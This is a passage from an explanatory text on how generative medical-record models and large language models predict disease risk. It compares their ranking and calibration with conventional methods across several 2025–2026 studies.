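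The type of network behind chatbots, which learns to predict the next piece of a text, can also learn to predict the next entry in a medical record. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, Delphi-2M, on the histories of 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large research cohort. Each history lists the person's diagnoses and age at each one, plus sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking.

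Delphi-2M uses a person's history to estimate a rate for each of 1,256 diseases and for death. Suppose the person's rate of heart attack is 0.01 a year and the other rates add up to 0.19. The average time to the next event is 1/0.20 = 5 years, and the chance that this event is a heart attack is 0.01/0.20 = 5%. To simulate a possible future, the software can draw an event and a time at random from these rates, add them to the history and repeat the process. The estimated risk of a heart attack within ten years is the proportion of simulated futures that contain one in that period.

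Delphi-2M had an average AUROC of about 0.76 for the next diagnosis in people left out of training, after allowing for age and sex. It did about as well as established scores for cardiovascular disease and dementia but worse than a single HbA1c blood test for diabetes. Shmatko and colleagues checked calibration in five-year age brackets, and the predicted rates closely matched the number of cases. They also simulated futures from age 60 for more than 63,000 people, and the simulated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 agreed well with the observed rates.

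These checks used people from the same cohort, and some of what Delphi-2M learned is specific to that cohort. UK Biobank recruited people aged about 40 to 70, so nobody in it died before joining, and the data understate mortality. Some participants' hospital records are also missing. Doctors diagnose septicaemia, a severe blood infection, almost entirely in hospital, and Delphi-2M gives people with any other hospital record an eightfold higher rate of it. Part of that difference is real, since people who have been in hospital are sicker, but part only reflects whose records were available. Predictions that rely on this difference can be well calibrated in UK Biobank and wrong in a country with complete records.

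Shmatko and colleagues tested Delphi-2M without changes on 1.93 million Danes. The average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test in UK Biobank. That is encouraging for ranking people by risk, but AUROC does not measure whether the predicted rates were right in Denmark.

### Simulated futures from Epic's records

Epic, the company behind the sepsis model, has far more data. Its Cosmos database combines records from 310 health systems. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, most of them Epic employees, trained a family of models called Comet on the records of 118 million Cosmos patients (*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, 2025). The records include medicines, laboratory results and procedures as well as diagnoses. Across 78 tasks, the largest model generally matched or beat regressions, boosted trees and neural networks trained separately for each task. It lost on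 every diagnosis task for patients treated for high cholesterol, and Waxler and colleagues do not know why.

They tested calibration on the number of office visits, emergency visits and hospital admissions in the next year. The calibration plots were good, and the expected calibration error fell as the models got larger. For disease outcomes they mainly compared AUROCs. In some of those tests they added patients with the event until there were at least 500. This has little effect on the AUROC, but the event rate no longer matches the one doctors would see.

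Simulation also adds random error. For the visit predictions, Comet simulated 25 futures per patient, so every predicted risk was a multiple of 4%. A patient with a true risk of 10% has a 7% chance (0.9²⁵) of having no events in any of the 25 simulations, which gives a predicted risk of zero. This noise spreads the predictions out, much as overfitting does, but more simulations would reduce it.

A model that uses a richer patient history can rank patients better without being better calibrated. In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), a network that used the sequence of each patient's blood tests ranked patients better than boosted trees or logistic regression did, but all three were about equally well calibrated after Platt scaling.

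### Asking a language model for a risk

A doctor can also describe a patient to a general-purpose language model and ask for a probability. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two OpenAI models on 1,500 patients from each of two hospital data sets. The two tasks were to predict discharge within 24 hours and transfer from the emergency department to intensive care. The study compared the models' answers with those of boosted trees trained on local data.

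| Model | Discharge: AUROC, Brier score | Intensive care: AUROC, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54, 0.384 | 0.52, 0.060 |
| GPT-4 | 0.63, 0.251 | 0.60, 0.219 |
| Boosted trees | 0.85, 0.134 | 0.89, 0.042 |

For discharge, both language models had a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score from predicting 50% for everyone. For intensive care, GPT-3.5 ranked patients hardly better than chance. Its Brier score of 0.060 was low probably because it gave nearly everyone a low risk of a rare event. Adding five similar patients to the prompt made little difference to how well GPT-4 ranked patients.

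Those models are now several generations old. *REACT-LLM* (2025) tested 15 later ones on seven tasks, and only one beat the traditional methods, on one measure for one task. *ClinicRealm* tested newer models trained to reason, among others, and disputes the view that language models generally do worse. Calibration is difficult to judge from this literature because, as *CURA* (2026) points out, most studies of language models for risk prediction concentrate on discrimination.

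### An advantage with a few tens of patients

Language models should have the best chance where there is almost no local data to learn from. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 the details and outcomes of 10, 20 or 50 patients and asked them to classify others. The tasks were to predict death from sepsis, the spread of stomach cancer to lymph nodes, and the type of leukaemia. All three data sets came out after the models' training cutoffs, so the models could not have memorized the answers.

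With 10 patients, the language models had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.94, about what the conventional methods achieved with 50. They beat every conventional method at that size, including TabPFN. The advantage disappeared when Bigan and Dufour replaced names such as "lactic acid" with column codes and standardized the values, so it must have come from medical knowledge in the models' training text. That knowledge acted somewhat like TabPFN's simulated tables but was specific to the disease.

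The raw probabilities were very poor, nearly all close to 0 or 1. Bigan and Dufour took them from the probability the model gave to its one-word answer, such as "dies", which need not be close to the patient's risk of death. Recalibration brought the Brier score to about the level of the best conventional methods. Platt scaling compressed the risks into a narrow range and sometimes reduced net benefit, so Bigan and Dufour preferred beta calibration, a version of Cox's equation with one more parameter. The calibration curves still varied widely between training samples, as expected when two or three parameters are estimated from a handful of patients.

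The difference in net benefit is less convincing than the difference in ranking, because the comparison was probably unfair to the conventional methods. Bigan and Dufour, who work for the company TinyPred, gave extra weight to the rarer outcome in the regressions, forests and boosted trees. This inflates predicted risks, and they did not recalibrate the models afterwards.

### Newer language models

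In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6-Sol to predict how long patients with one of five kinds of cancer would live, without giving it any examples. The patients came from two sources, a public data set and private records that could not have been in GPT-5.6-Sol's training data. They compared its predictions with those of random survival forests, a version of random forests for survival times, trained on patients from the same source.

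The language model's average error was often close to the forest's, and for prostate cancer in the public data it was smaller, at 5.5 years against 6.6. But the forest ranked patients better for every cancer in both groups, with a c-index of 0.82 against 0.75 for those same prostate patients. A model can have a reasonable average error by predicting roughly the typical survival for each cancer and stage, without separating similar patients well. Errors of several years are also large for someone making plans.

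GPT-5.6-Sol increasingly underestimated survival at longer times. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues tested its calibration by checking, for example, whether a tenth of patients had died by the time at which the model put their chance of having died at 10%. The model failed this test in most cases, but the paper is inconsistent about how many. They report in the results that it failed for every cancer in both groups, but in the discussion they describe it as well calibrated for two cancers in the private records.

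Further training can considerably improve a language model's risk estimates. *TRIAGE* (2026) trained one to predict outcomes from irregularly timed hospital measurements and to explain its predictions. The model was first trained on worked examples. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good predictions, then reduced its average expected calibration error from 0.180 to 0.038 and its Brier score from 0.138 to 0.077. The trained model's average AUROC was 0.873, against 0.870 for the best specialized network. GPT-5.1 without such training scored far lower. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) uses the log score, a strictly proper scoring rule, as the reward.
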